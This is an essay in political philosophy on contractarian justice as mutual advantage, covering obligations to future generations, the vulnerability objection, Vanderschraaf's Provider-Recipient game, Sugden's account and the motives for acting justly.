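Even if generation 5 can't reward restraint, perhaps the expectation that it would refuse to cooperate could deter a lack of restraint. Kevin Sauvé argued in 1995 that Gauthier's theory can't require saving for the future, because if every generation waits for earlier ones to save first, saving never begins. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) with a game that overlapping generations play repeatedly.

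Arrhenius gives a simplified version. People live for eighty years, and one person is born every twenty years, so four people of different ages share a cornfield in each period. Someone who cooperates gets a payoff of twice the number of cooperators. Someone who shirks gets 3 more than that, so if nobody cooperates, each gets 3.

Everyone cooperates until the last period of their life, when they shirk because nobody can punish them afterwards. If anyone shirks earlier, cooperation ends for good. In each period the three younger people get 6 and the oldest gets 9, so a whole life is worth 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27. Someone who shirks in their first period gets 7, and then only 3 in each of the remaining three, for a total of 16, so cooperating is the better choice.

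Now suppose the people in period 1 can use a fertiliser that raises their harvest but makes the soil useless from period 5 onwards. With nothing to cooperate for in period 5, people in period 4 have no future cooperation to lose, so they all shirk. People in period 3 can foresee this, so they shirk too, and the same reasoning applies to periods 2 and 1. If the people in period 1 chose the fertiliser, they would destroy their own cooperation and get 3 each, so they do better to rule it out.

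Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all the generations before it. In his account, the living avoid ruining the soil because they are self-interested and expect later people to act rationally. He doesn't claim that the living have an obligation to posterity.

Heath offers pensions as a real case. Many Canadian baby boomers paid too little into the Canada Pension Plan and left younger people to make up the difference. According to Heath, some of them came to expect that younger people would refuse, which gave them a motive to leave the plan themselves. So the expectation of a later refusal can undermine cooperation now. Because pensioners depend on younger workers who are already alive or soon will be, the case is good evidence about people whose lives overlap, but much weaker evidence about a harm that arrives after everyone responsible has died.

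### Harms that nobody can punish

Arrhenius doubts Heath's method of reasoning backward from the last period to the first, because the same method leads to the surprise exam paradox. A teacher announces a surprise exam for next week. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would expect it. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on, until they conclude that there will be no exam. The teacher then gives one on Wednesday, and it surprises them. Heath's argument may still be sound, but it requires people to be very confident in the rationality of others several generations away.

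In his better objection, Arrhenius accepts the method. Heath's argument works against a harm that makes cooperation pointless forever, but many harms are temporary. Suppose the fertiliser makes the soil useless in period 5 only. People born in periods 3 and 4 can then expect to benefit from cooperation after the bad period, so they keep cooperating. The person born in period 4 would get 22 over a lifetime by cooperating, compared with 14 by shirking at once.

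Everyone who uses the fertiliser therefore ends up better off. Each of the four people in period 1 gains 3. The youngest lives long enough to lose 2 in period 4, when cooperation partly breaks down, but still has a net gain of 1. Together the four gain 10, while the next four people to be born lose a total of 18. Arrhenius adds that the people in period 6 could use the fertiliser again, and that this pattern could repeat indefinitely.

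He also calculates that if *g* generations are alive at the same time, people will continue to cooperate through a harm that lasts up to *g* − 2 generations. The limit is two generations when four overlap, and six when eight overlap, as in Heath's own model. It therefore depends on how finely we divide people into generations, which is a strange thing for a duty of justice to depend on.

Two more of his cases work even if the harm never ends. In one, the fertiliser permanently reduces what people can get by cooperating to barely more than the 3 they would get without cooperating. Later people still cooperate, because they still get slightly more by doing so. In the other, it reduces the reward for cooperating to 1 and the alternative to 0, perhaps because the rivers have no fish left. Because their ancestors left them so badly off, later generations must cooperate to survive, and so will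 cooperate more reliably than ever.

Heath can reply that people might refuse to go along with unfair policies as well as ruinous ones, which is Gauthier's narrow compliance. This reply has some force. If everyone expects cooperation to end after a generation misuses the soil, nobody gains by cooperating alone, since a lone cooperator gets 2 and a shirker gets 3. The threat would then be self-enforcing, and it would deter anyone who expects to live for at least one more period.

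But the opposite expectation would also sustain itself. If everyone expects people to tolerate the fertiliser, nobody gains by being the only one to protest. The person born in period 2 would get 22 over a lifetime if people tolerated it and 12 if cooperation ended, so she has good reason to hope for tolerance. Self-interest can support either practice once it exists, but it does not determine which one people should have.

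Heath uses an imaginary bargain between generations to decide which policies count as acceptable, a question on which he says game theory leaves the theorist "free, quite literally, to make something up." Arrhenius rightly objects that the imaginary bargain then determines what is just, and that the theory no longer derives justice from rational self-interest. Heath usefully shows that self-interested people could maintain a fair practice of saving, but not that they have a self-interested reason to choose that practice over one that exploits their descendants.

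Stephen Gardiner (2009) makes a broader criticism of the chain in *A Contract on Future Generations?*. He argues that Gauthier's and Rawls's versions are both inadequate, and that generations face a worse problem than the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but a generation that starts to restrain itself only loses, because the benefits go to later generations. Each later generation will want its predecessors to have shown restraint but can't influence them. Gardiner also describes a "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself and the burdens on its successors build up.

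Gosseries argues that a chain theorist has to show both that every generation gains from the shared rules and that each has a reason to keep them when it can't meet the generations it affects. Even then, every generation might accept a rule that lets the inheritance slowly shrink. If each passes on 5% less than it inherited, its successors will still prefer that to starting with nothing, but after ten generations about 60% of the original inheritance will be left.

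### Would love for one's children be enough?

Hubin thinks it is hard to make sense of owing something now to someone who does not exist yet. He argues that we have duties *regarding* future generations that we do not owe *to* them. Parents usually see their children's welfare as part of their own. Rational people choosing principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would know this, so they would agree to save for the next generation to protect interests they may turn out to have.

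Affection could also hold Gauthier's chain together, but only if it is strong. Suppose each generation gives its children's welfare half the weight of its own, and that the children's welfare includes their concern for their own children. Generation 5's loss of 100 then counts as 50 for generation 4, 25 for generation 3 and 12.5 for generation 2. Generation 2 would gain only 2 from the policy, so it has a reason to object while generation 1 is still alive. If the weight is only a quarter, the loss counts as about 1.6 for generation 2, which is less than its gain, so nobody objects.

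Hubin accepts that duties of this kind reach only as far as people's concern does. If people didn't care even about the next generation, he says, they would have no duty of justice regarding it. Generation 5's protection therefore depends on how its ancestors feel, just as the protection of Hume's powerless creatures depends on our compassion.

More recently, Fausto Corvino has argued that future people already do something for us, because we benefit now from expecting them to be economically active. A pension fund, for example, will buy a fifty-year bond only if it expects someone to be there to repay it. Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, replies that this isn't the relation that theories of justice as reciprocity require, and that a contract between generations would not produce Corvino's principle of leaving future people enough to carry on our projects.

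Wiseman's reply seems right, at least for mutual advantage. Farmers benefit from expecting rain without bargaining with it, and bond buyers can likewise benefit from expecting future people to pay. But future people can't withhold anything if we treat them badly. The bond gives its buyers a reason to want society to be solvent in fifty years, but no reason to prevent harms that would leave future people able to pay.

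### Barry's own view of what we owe posterity

Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, starts from the equality of all human beings, including those not yet born, so he doesn't need a chain between generations. He holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances for which they are not responsible. Nobody is responsible for being born late, so it is unjust to leave later people a planet that offers them fewer opportunities than we have.

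His standard is equal opportunity across generations, which he distinguishes from satisfying people's preferences. People adapt to what they have. Someone who grows up without forests may not miss them, but has still lost something. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, we could treat our descendants justly by making sure they never learned what they were missing.

Barry thinks justice between generations requires sustainability, which means that people must indefinitely preserve the capacity to lead a good life. The requirement applies per person, so if a population doubles, it isn't enough to pass on the same total. He also thinks people are responsible for the size of the population, and can't treat it as a natural fact to which justice must adjust.

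Generation 1's policy fails this test if it leaves the members of generation 5 with fewer opportunities than generation 1 had. The policy might be acceptable if generation 1 also left them something that made up for the damage. Gosseries gives the example of a generation that uses up oil but passes on solar technology and the education needed to use it. Such substitution has limits, because technology itself requires materials, and Barry thinks it is wrong to treat nature merely as a resource to exploit.

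One might object that generation 1 wrongs no particular person. John Stuart Mill defined an injustice as a wrong to an "assignable person", and Barry (1999), in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, notes that this definition would make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly. A related difficulty, the non-identity problem, is that a policy can change who is born, so the people it seems to harm might never have existed without it. Howarth, in *Intergenerational Justice*, considers this problem and still argues that standards of fair distribution among contemporaries can apply between generations.

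Gosseries has a good answer to the simpler worry that people who don't exist can't have rights. Suppose a company makes poisonous baby food, and a child conceived after the food left the factory eats it and falls ill. The company can't defend itself by saying that the child did not exist when it made the food. Once she exists, the child has a right not to be poisoned, and the company could have foreseen that its food would harm someone like her.

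Barry's account explains why the policy is unjust, which Gauthier's chain can't do, but it gives generation 1 no selfish reason to obey. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* quotes a later remark of Barry's, from 2003, that justice will require more than people are likely to do, whether we make its demands more or less strict.

### Future people and powerless people now

C has no claim in Gauthier's theory because of what C can't do. The members of generation 5, by contrast, may be as strong, clever and hard-working as anyone in generation 1, and could be excellent partners for their own contemporaries. They are useless to generation 1 because of when they live. So a person can be fully capable of contributing and resisting, and still have no bargaining power with the people whose decisions matter most to them.

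It also isn't enough to be connected to powerful people through others. Generation 5's only link to generation 1 is through the generations in between, who will defend its interests only if they share its losses or care about it. A powerless person alive today may depend on relatives, customers or voters in the same way. If A needs B, and B cares about C, A has a reason to treat C decently, but only in matters that B notices and minds enough to act on.

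Unlike future people, powerless people who are alive now can tell us what they want. Generation 1 has to guess what generation 5 would reject, and even an honest guess about which resources people will need in a century may be wrong. A and B can ask C whether 5 is enough to live on. For Barry, who wants rules that nobody could reasonably reject, C's answer is evidence about what justice requires, and A and B have little excuse for ignoring it. Under a theory of mutual advantage, C's answer matters only if C can do something when A and B ignore it.

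The second is that somebody may have made them powerless. Future people cannot bargain with us because they live after us, not because anyone arranged it. But suppose F lives by fishing and sells his catch to A. A burns F's boat, takes over the fishing ground, and then says that F has nothing to offer. F is now in C's position, and A benefits from having put him there. Barry would object to leaving F with nothing, no matter how F lost his living. Gauthier has a further reason to object, because the proviso requires A to compensate F for the loss. But the boat also gave A a reason to bargain with F, so F's claim to compensation is strongest when A has the least to gain from paying it.

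## Attempts to include the vulnerable without giving up mutual advantage

Contractarians who want to protect people who can neither contribute nor resist can try to show that others gain by including them. Most replies to the vulnerability objection take this approach. Contractarians can also drop the contribution requirement, the condition that only people who add to the cooperative surplus have a claim to a share of it. Peter Vanderschraaf does this, and uses a game-theoretic model to argue that self-interested people could still follow the resulting rules.

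### Help that pays for itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that many disabled people already contribute, or could do so with rehabilitation or changes to their surroundings. Others would then gain by paying for this help and asking for contributions in return.

Suppose E adds 5 to A and B's output and needs 8 to live on, and training that costs 2 a year would raise E's contribution to 12. After paying for the training and E's needs, A and B would have 2 more than they had without E, so they should pay. If the training raised E's contribution only to 9, they would be 1 worse off than without E and would have no selfish reason to provide it, even though E would be producing more than E consumed.

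Eriksson applies the same test to a whole society. If more jobs required physical strength and fewer required people to process a lot of information, fewer cognitive impairments would be disabling. But a large redesign is expensive, and self-interested people who don't need it will pay for it only if the extra output is worth more to them than it costs. Becker's argument therefore includes people whose extra output would cover their needs and the price of helping them, but not C, who would produce nothing however much help he had.

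### Insurance against becoming disabled

Becker proposes social insurance for people whom rehabilitation can't help. Either A or B could have an accident or fall seriously ill, so each has a selfish reason to join a scheme that would support them if they could no longer work.

Under mutual advantage, people can have a claim of justice long after their last contribution, even when they have nothing left to offer. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, points out that one benefit of justice is that people fulfil their contracts, so justice must require insurance companies to pay injured members. Self-interested healthy members also have a reason to insist on payment, since a scheme that abandoned people when they were injured would be worthless to everyone still in it.

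The difficulty is that C is already disabled. Suppose care for one disabled person costs 100. In a group of a hundred people, one has been disabled from birth, and each of the other ninety-nine is healthy but has a 2% chance of becoming disabled. The expected cost is 99 × 2 + 100 = 298, so an equal premium would be 2.98. The healthy members could insure one another for 2 each, so they would do better to leave the hundredth person out. They could also admit him at a premium matching his risk, but that would be 100, the full price of his care.

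As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the scheme works only if everyone agrees to equal premiums before knowing their own condition. Rawls's veil of ignorance would produce such an agreement, but Gauthier's theory has no veil. A contractualist could argue that nobody could reasonably reject equal premiums, but would then have to explain why the same argument doesn't cover every other kind of bad luck.

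Prospective parents could also insure against having a disabled child, which would cover some people who are disabled from birth. But the child would be covered only if the parents had bought a policy, and nobody could buy one for C now.

### Trust and good behaviour as contributions

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, also writing in 2005, looked for a contribution that people can make without producing anything. Cooperation depends on trust, and the more people trust one another, the less they have to spend on enforcing agreements. Someone who relies on others for care can choose to put aside the fear of neglect and betrayal. Doing so helps create a climate of trust, which Silvers and Francis count as a contribution to the social good.

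Eriksson doubts that self-interested people would value this trust enough to support someone in return. People without disabilities can be trusting too, and disabled people differ in temperament like everyone else, so some of them will not show such trust. A woman whose carers neglect her has good reason to distrust them, but under the proposal her distrust would weaken her claim to better care. Permanently unconscious people can't choose to trust anyone, so the proposal excludes them.

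Others suggest that vulnerable people contribute love. Eriksson thinks this would make relationships unhealthy, because the vulnerable person would starve if they failed to please, while the other could look for love and money anywhere. In *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual benefit"), Eriksson (2024) adds that a mother may value her disabled son's affection enough to support him, but her neighbours don't receive that affection and so have no reason to share the expense.

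Obeying the law is another possible contribution, since businesses and workers both benefit from low crime. But Eriksson points out that the conditions that stop people from working often stop them from causing much trouble. If obeying the law counted as a contribution, the size of a person's claim would depend on their capacity for blackmail. It might be fairer if people who refrain from crime were entitled only to the same restraint from others. This would give someone who can't work some protection from assault, but not food. C, who is harmless, has no restraint to offer and so would get neither.

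### Standing through someone who cares

The philosopher Andrew Cohen argues that a contributor can secure moral standing for someone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs Bob by breaking their agreement, and she also wrongs Rosko.

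Suppose B loves C in this way and refuses to work with A unless A helps feed C. If they set aside 5 for C before dividing the rest, A and B each keep 27.5. A could make only 10 alone, so A has a reason to accept.

But A can bargain too, and might tell B to feed C out of B's own 30. B would rather live on 25 than let C starve, and would still have much more than 10, so A may be able to keep the full 30. The more B loves C, the better this tactic works. Gauthier assumed that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, and he warned that fellow-feeling can become "a source of exploitation". Susan Dimock argues that bargaining over such feelings would be especially risky for women, because most cultures train them to put others' well-being first. Cohen's proposal could thus bring C into the contract at the expense of B, who looks after him.

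Julia Tanner objects to Cohen that standing of this kind depends on what contributors happen to want. They may agree to protect dogs but not rats, and may protect dogs only when it doesn't interfere with anything they care about more. The same applies to people. According to Eriksson, Vanderschraaf rejects the argument because it makes justice partial. She adds that most severely disabled children have parents who love them, but may have nobody who does after their parents die.

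### How the Provider-Recipient game works

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that critics are wrong to assume that justice as mutual advantage must include a contribution requirement. His example, the Provider-Recipient game, is meant to show that a society based on mutual advantage can extend the benefits of justice to people who cannot contribute. He uses the game again in *Strategic Justice*.

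As Eriksson describes the game, people meet in pairs over an indefinite number of periods, with a different partner each time. Chance gives each person one of three roles in each period:

- A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other person.
- An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it. Rejecting it destroys the whole good, so that neither of them gets anything.
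- An inactive recipient can't do anything, and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

Most people play all three roles at different times. Inactive periods represent childhood, illness and old age. The game can also include people who are inactive all their lives, such as C.

A provider has reason to make a decent offer to an active recipient, who could otherwise destroy the good. It is harder to explain why a provider would give anything to an inactive one. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 to a person and half of it is worth 0.71, because the first half of a meal matters more than the second. A provider who shares equally with an inactive recipient gives up 0.29, while the recipient gains 0.71. If everyone shares, anyone who is the provider and the inactive recipient equally often therefore gains 0.42 for every two such meetings, compared with what they would get if providers shared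 only with active recipients.

Each provider would do better still if the others shared and she didn't. Vanderschraaf prevents this by labelling people "innocent" or "guilty". A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent. Providers offer half to innocent people and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

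Suppose that in each period a person is equally likely to be a provider facing an active recipient, a provider facing an inactive one, an active recipient, or an inactive recipient. If everyone is innocent, she gets 0.71 in all four cases. If she is guilty, she gets 1 when she provides for an inactive recipient, because she keeps everything, and 0 in the other three cases, so she averages 0.25. A provider who cheats an inactive recipient therefore gains 0.29 once and loses an average of about 0.46 in every later period. Cheating leaves her worse off if the chance of another period is always above about 39%.

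This makes equal sharing an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by acting differently alone. C benefits because he never makes an offer and so can never become guilty. Every provider who meets him has to give him half or become guilty herself.

One part of the punishment is hard to explain by self-interest. An active recipient who rejects a generous offer from a guilty provider loses 0.71, and accepting it would not make her guilty, since only a stingy offer does that. But the equilibrium doesn't depend on her rejecting such offers. Providers keep more for themselves when they give nothing to guilty people, so self-interest gives them a reason to carry out that part of the punishment. With the payoffs above, their refusal to give is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another period is at least 59%, even if active recipients accept every offer.

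### How often a person has to be inactive

Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky person who faces an inactive recipient every time she is a provider. She has to give away half the good each time if the rule requires sharing with everyone, but can keep all of it if the rule requires sharing only with active recipients. Eriksson reports that she still does better under the rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

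Simple payoffs reproduce this figure. Let the whole good be worth 1 and half of it √½, or about 0.7071, as it would be if the value of a share were the square root of its size. Let v be the fraction of the time that she is inactive, and suppose she is a provider the rest of the time.

When she is inactive, the rule of sharing with everyone gives her √½ instead of nothing, so her average gain is v√½. When she is a provider, it leaves her with √½ instead of 1, so her average loss is (1 − v)(1 − √½). The gain is larger when

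v√½ > (1 − v)(1 − √½).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

v√½ > 1 − √½ − v + v√½.

The term v√½ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

v > 1 − √½ ≈ 0.2929.

The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that Vanderschraaf used something like these payoffs. The calculation assumes that she is a provider whenever she is active. If she spent half of her active time as an active recipient, she would get half the good in those periods under either rule, and the threshold would fall to about 0.17.

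The same reasoning works for any payoff. If half the good is worth a fraction h of the whole, she gains when v is greater than 1 − h. If she finds half nearly as good as the whole, with h at 0.9, she gains when she is inactive more than a tenth of the time. If she values the second half as much as the first, that threshold rises to half the time. The game is therefore a form of insurance, and it appeals most to people who would give up some of what they have in good times to avoid having nothing in bad ones.

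### Sharing with everyone except C

Eriksson points out that contributors have a better option than sharing with everyone or sharing only with active recipients. They can share with everyone except people who are visibly and permanently inactive.

Suppose one recipient in ten is permanently inactive, and everyone can tell who they are. Over 19 periods, a typical contributor is a provider ten times, an active recipient six times and temporarily inactive three times. The ten recipients she meets as a provider are six active people, three temporarily inactive people and one who is permanently inactive. With the same payoffs as before, the results are:

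| Whom providers share with | A contributor's total over 19 periods | What a permanently inactive person gets per meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active recipients only | 12.5 | 0 |
| Everyone | 13.4 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 13.7 | 0 |

As Vanderschraaf says, contributors prefer sharing with everyone to sharing only with active recipients. But they would rather exclude only the permanently inactive, because they would then keep their insurance against illness and old age without supporting people who will never support them in return.

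Contributors could enforce this rule in much the same way, except that refusing a permanently inactive person wouldn't make anyone guilty. Eriksson observes that, with the right punishments, self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. Vanderschraaf's punishments explain why a provider would share with C once everyone else enforces a rule that requires it, but not why contributors would choose to enforce that rule when they would all do better without it.

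An anonymous reviewer suggested to Eriksson that contributors benefit from both rules, so a theory of mutual advantage could allow either. She replies that choosing the less profitable rule isn't in their interest, so they would need another motive, such as altruism. Her reply is strong against a theory like Gauthier's, in which people choose their terms together and know all the facts. It is weaker against a theory of conventions, because people may inherit a convention that nobody chose. If a society already shares with C, a single provider who stops sharing will be punished. Contributors can profit from excluding C only if enough of them change the rule together.

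That offers little protection in a country with a legislature. In her later article, Eriksson considers two reasons why self-interested people might leave the more generous rule alone. They might be unable to tell who will never contribute, or keeping track might cost too much. The cost could matter, since contributors in the example gain only about 2% by excluding C, and even a cheap system of checks might use that up. Eriksson answers that severe disabilities are often easy to observe. She also notes that many benefits go specifically to people with such disabilities, so a government could save the money by abolishing those benefits. C's access to special care would therefore be less secure than his access to things everyone needs, such as street lighting.

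Eriksson also considers a rule that nobody may refuse membership to anyone else. Contributors might then leave and form their own group, which is easy for people who share a vegetable garden but hard for the citizens of a state. Even if they stayed, they could make each person's share proportional to what that person contributes, so C would be a member but receive nothing.

### The moral assumption in "contribute if you can"

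Vanderschraaf weakens the contribution requirement so that people must contribute only if they can. He had criticised Gauthier for bringing morality into the bargain at the outset. Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf does the same, because under the weaker requirement self-interested people must ignore that they lose by sharing with C.

Eriksson's 2024 article opens with an example that helps explain why the weaker requirement is so appealing. Five people grow tomatoes together, and an outsider who did none of the work asks for some. Most people would say the growers may refuse without being unjust. She thinks this judgement is strongest if the outsider chose not to help, and much weaker if he wanted to help but couldn't, especially if he has no other way to survive. Her distinction is convincing, but it is a moral one. Feeding a man who couldn't help leaves the growers with just as few tomatoes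 as feeding one who wouldn't. They do have a selfish reason to refuse the man who wouldn't help, since refusing might persuade him to work, but this gives them no reason to feed the man who couldn't.

The game also starts from a given list of members. Vanderschraaf himself says that, without a contribution requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He concludes that the theory's real danger is including too much. The labels can't solve this problem, because a creature that never makes an offer can never be labeled guilty. Something outside the game has to determine who belongs in it, and if the contributors decide by self-interest alone, they will leave C out.

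### Sugden's workers

Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, offers another account of how people like C come to be protected. He bases it on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too ill or injured to work, his fellow workers took up a voluntary collection for him.

In Sugden's model of this practice, one randomly selected worker is sick in each period, and the others decide whether to contribute. Everyone starts in good standing. A worker loses good standing if he fails to give to a sick colleague who has it, and regains it the next time he makes a required contribution. Workers punish a colleague in bad standing by keeping their money when he is sick, so punishing him costs them nothing.

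Suppose ten workers each give 1 to whoever is sick, and each gift is worth 3 to a man without wages. Over ten weeks in which everyone is sick once, each worker gives 9 and receives gifts worth 27, a gain of 18. Now an eleventh person joins, who falls sick as often as the others but can never give anything, and the group decides that he is always in good standing. Over eleven weeks, each of the ten workers gives 10 and still receives gifts worth 27, a gain of 17. The scheme is still well worth having, though each worker would gain 1 more without the newcomer.

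Sugden accepts that a rule like this can be a convention, as long as the group doesn't have too many members who can't contribute. But he denies that the workers and the newcomer have a mutually advantageous relationship. He imagines mutual aid beginning with agreements between pairs of people, such as two farmers who help with each other's harvest. A farmer would not make such an agreement with somebody who could never help him.

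He suggests that the newcomer is included in a different way. People used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute can easily come to understand it as requiring everyone who isn't sick to contribute if they can. They may also find it inhumane to refuse a fellow worker who can't meet the entry requirements through no fault of his own. Once the wider rule is established, self-interest helps maintain it, since anyone who breaks it loses his good standing. People also resent those who break a rule they were relying on, and bystanders sympathise with that resentment, so people come to see the rule as a moral obligation.

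This is more believable than the idea that egoists would include C by calculation, and it fits Hume, who expected moral feelings to grow up around rules that began in self-interest. Eriksson also thinks an explanatory approach is promising, and she reports that Vanderschraaf describes his project as mainly explanatory. She suggests that people may have evolved a tendency to share with anyone in need because it wasn't worth the effort to work out who would recover. But these accounts explain why people share with C, and an egoist who understands the explanation can still ask why he should go on sharing.

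Sugden doesn't think Hume needs to answer this egoist by calling the duty to C a duty of justice. In the *Treatise*, Hume used "justice" for the rules about stable possession, transfer by consent and keeping promises. He put the duty to help people in need under humanity, but Sugden argues that Hume didn't think this duty was any weaker. Hume wrote that a rich man "lies under a moral obligation" to give some of what he can spare to people in need. The law at the time also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, duties of justice and duties of humanity differ only in the psychological causes of the feelings behind them.

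Eriksson replies that people take an accusation of injustice much more seriously than one of meanness, and that someone who has to appeal to benevolence is in a weaker position than someone who can claim a share. The parish example partly answers her, since it shows that a government can turn a duty of humanity into enforceable support. But the support has to come from sympathy, law or habit, and Sugden doesn't claim to derive it from mutual advantage.

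### Possible protection and guaranteed protection

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three versions of the vulnerability objection. A critic might say that a theory of mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, or that it probably won't protect them.

The Provider-Recipient game is a counterexample to the claim that a morality of mutual advantage cannot protect people who can neither contribute nor resist. It shows that a rule can give half to people who will never give anything back, that self-interested people can have good reason to keep this rule if others do, and that contributors can prefer it to a rule of sharing only with people who can retaliate. This matters because both Gauthier and his critics had thought that such a morality had no place for these people.

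Van Schoelandt accepts that mutual-advantage theorists can't guarantee protection, and says they must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. The philosopher Jeppe von Platz thinks critics were demanding one all along. On his view, their objection is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, so an example of concern for the vulnerable in some situations doesn't answer it.

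Whether the demand is excessive depends on what the theory has to guarantee. No theory can ensure that people will feed C, and it would be unfair to reject mutual advantage for that. But a theory can imply that leaving C to starve is unjust whatever anyone gains by it, and Barry's does. Vanderschraaf's implies this only where sharing with C is already the rule, and if contributors later agreed to exclude him, it would give no grounds for calling the new rule unjust. So von Platz is right about the more important guarantee.

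The game also leaves open whether anyone owes C anything. Van Schoelandt notes that a theory might extend the benefits of justice to the vulnerable because contributors owe this to one another. The provider seems to be in this position, since she shares with C to avoid what other contributors will do to her if she doesn't. If they all agreed to excuse her, she would have no reason to share.

Van Schoelandt recommends studying the conditions that make protection more or less likely. In the game, C's prospects are best when contributors are often inactive themselves, when they would much rather have half all the time than everything some of the time, and when they can't easily tell who will never recover. Her prospects are worst when contributors have little to fear from inactivity. Someone with enough savings to live on through any illness doesn't need anyone's offer when she is inactive,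 so she loses by sharing and gains nothing from the rule. The others can punish her for refusing only while she still needs something from them.

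## What would make the strong behave justly without a bargain

Someone who needs nothing from anyone has no selfish reason to share with C, who can neither contribute nor resist. Barry holds that she must share anyway, because C could reasonably reject any rule that lets him starve. But he also holds that a theory of justice must identify a motive for behaving justly. He used that requirement against Gauthier, so his own theory must meet it too.

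Jonathan Wolff asks why a theory of justice should have to say anything about motivation. Cross answers on Barry's behalf that we expect justice to change what people do, and that rules can't do that unless people have some motive to follow them. Wolff has a point, since robbing C would be wrong even if no robber had any motive to stop, but that alone would not protect C.

### The wish to justify oneself to others

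Barry takes the motive for behaving justly from Scanlon, who holds that people want to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds the others could not reasonably reject. If A lets C go hungry, the only explanation A can offer is that the food was worth a little more to him than C's life, and that C couldn't stop him. A person with Scanlon's motive doesn't want to be left with only that explanation, even if C never asks for one.

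*Justice as Something Else*, a critical essay, points out that people in Scanlon's theory seek agreement because they share a desire for it, and need not become better off by reaching it. Their motive therefore differs from wanting a bargain and can extend to people with nothing to offer. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He is drawn to the idea that the justifiability of our actions to others is central to morality.

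It is hard to convince anyone who doesn't recognise this motive in himself that people have it. In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi thinks that Scanlon's account of moral motivation is an underrated attraction of his theory, but accepts that others may not find it attractive.

Barry needs a political version of the motive, and he says his argument presupposes a desire to live in a society "whose members all freely accept its rules of justice". He thinks most people have some such desire, whatever else they believe about how to live, because they see the importance of being able to justify the rules they want others to obey. Diemut Bubeck replies, in the 1998 collection on Barry's book, that this works only for people already in the habit of restraining and justifying their behaviour on moral, ethical or religious grounds. Barry can accept that, but such habits need practice, and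 people get little practice at justifying themselves when nobody can challenge them.

### Is the motive weakest where C needs it most?

A contractarian can press this point. In a village of equals, a man who cheats his neighbour has to face him the next morning. A landlord who lives in the capital may never meet the tenants he evicts, and his friends will probably tell him that the tenants were lazy. He may still want to be able to justify himself, but he finds it very easy to believe that he can. Hume's remark that the colonists abandoned humanity along with justice once they were strong enough fits this pattern.

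Barry's own theory somewhat supports the contractarian, since equal power is one of his "circumstances of impartiality". If people are most likely to agree on just terms when they are equally powerful, then C can't expect much from an agreement with A.

The more people a theory of justice covers, the less dependable the motive it can appeal to. Gauthier can appeal to self-interest because he limits justice to people whom the strong benefit from treating justly. Barry covers everyone, so he has to ask the strong to accept losses, and some of them may not care enough to do so.

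How much they have to care depends on the size of the loss. Feeding C takes 2.5 of A's 30, so A will do it if being able to justify himself is worth at least 2.5 to him. The stronger neighbour in the pasture example gives up 27 by keeping the old equal terms, which requires a motive more than ten times as strong. A fairly weak moral motive might therefore keep C alive without getting anyone an equal share. It would also be too weak if there were many people like C. Feeding ten of them would take 25 from A and 25 from B, leaving each with 5, which is less than they could make alone.

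Barry replies that self-interest doesn't secure compliance either, as the pasture example illustrates. In *Justice & its motives*, Weithman (2021) raises a related doubt about Vanderschraaf's theory. He argues that it relies on principles prior to the conventions of justice, and that Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why people would take an interest in those principles. If so, mutual advantage theory also needs a further motive.

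Barry's reply only partly succeeds when A deals with B, whose cooperation A needs. A has no self-interested reason for restraint with C, so even an unreliable moral motive is an improvement. How unreliable it is depends on what people do when the other person can't refuse, which economists have studied in many experiments.

### Dividing money with and without a veto

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In a dictator game, the recipient has to take whatever the dictator gives. Comparing the two games shows how much of a proposer's generosity depends on the other person's power to refuse.

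Responders have real power over proposers because they will turn down money to punish low offers. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) cites an American experiment with $10 at stake in which responders rejected 28% of positive offers, and at least half of the offers of 30% or less. A selfish proposer therefore has good reason to offer more than a few cents.

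In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games with and without real payments. The results of the two games differed significantly when players were paid, so the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain proposers' offers. Doubling the money made no difference. More than half of the paid dictators still gave something, and the average gift was roughly 20% of the money.

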